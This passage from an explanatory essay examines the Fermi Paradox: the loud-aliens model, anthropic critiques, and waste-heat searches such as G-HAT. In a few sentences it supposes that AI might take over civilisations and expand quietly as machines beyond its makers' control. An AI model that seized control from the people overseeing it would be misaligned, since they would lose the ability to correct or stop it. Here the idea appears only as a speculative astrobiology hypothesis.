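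Their model has three parameters: how the chance of a loud civilisation appearing rises over time, how common such civilisations are, and how fast they expand. The researchers think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four. They conclude that loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On these figures, a place like ours had about an even chance of still being outside their control, so Earth's being outside it is little evidence against the model.

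In the model, the loud civilisations need not be machines, and their makers may or may not have survived. The model also assumes that our early date needs explaining. A critic of this kind of reasoning points out that early humans would exist whether or not aliens later filled the universe. On that view, our date is very weak evidence, and it counts slightly against loud aliens, since they would have occupied some of the places where we might have evolved. *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* raises a related problem for the idea that we are simply the first: in an extremely large universe, the filter would have to be implausibly strong for nobody to have come before us by now.

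Machine civilisations might also be hard to see. An AI system whose goals needed only the resources of its own solar system would have no reason to leave it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines could even spread widely without producing the signs that astronomers look for. One such sign is waste heat. The G-HAT survey searched data from the WISE infrared telescope for galaxies in which a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into heat, and found no obvious cases. This is good evidence that few civilisations consume most of a galaxy's energy, but it does not rule out those that give off less heat.

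If quiet expansion is possible, the empty sky is weak evidence of how often AI takes over, and Garrett's short-lived civilisations could have left working machines behind. Quiet expansion is hard to test for with telescopes, because the machines are quiet by definition. But machines that reached our solar system might have left something in it. Davies and Wagner suggested searching detailed images of the Moon for alien artefacts, and a single piece of non-human technology there would be decisive evidence that such machines had come here.
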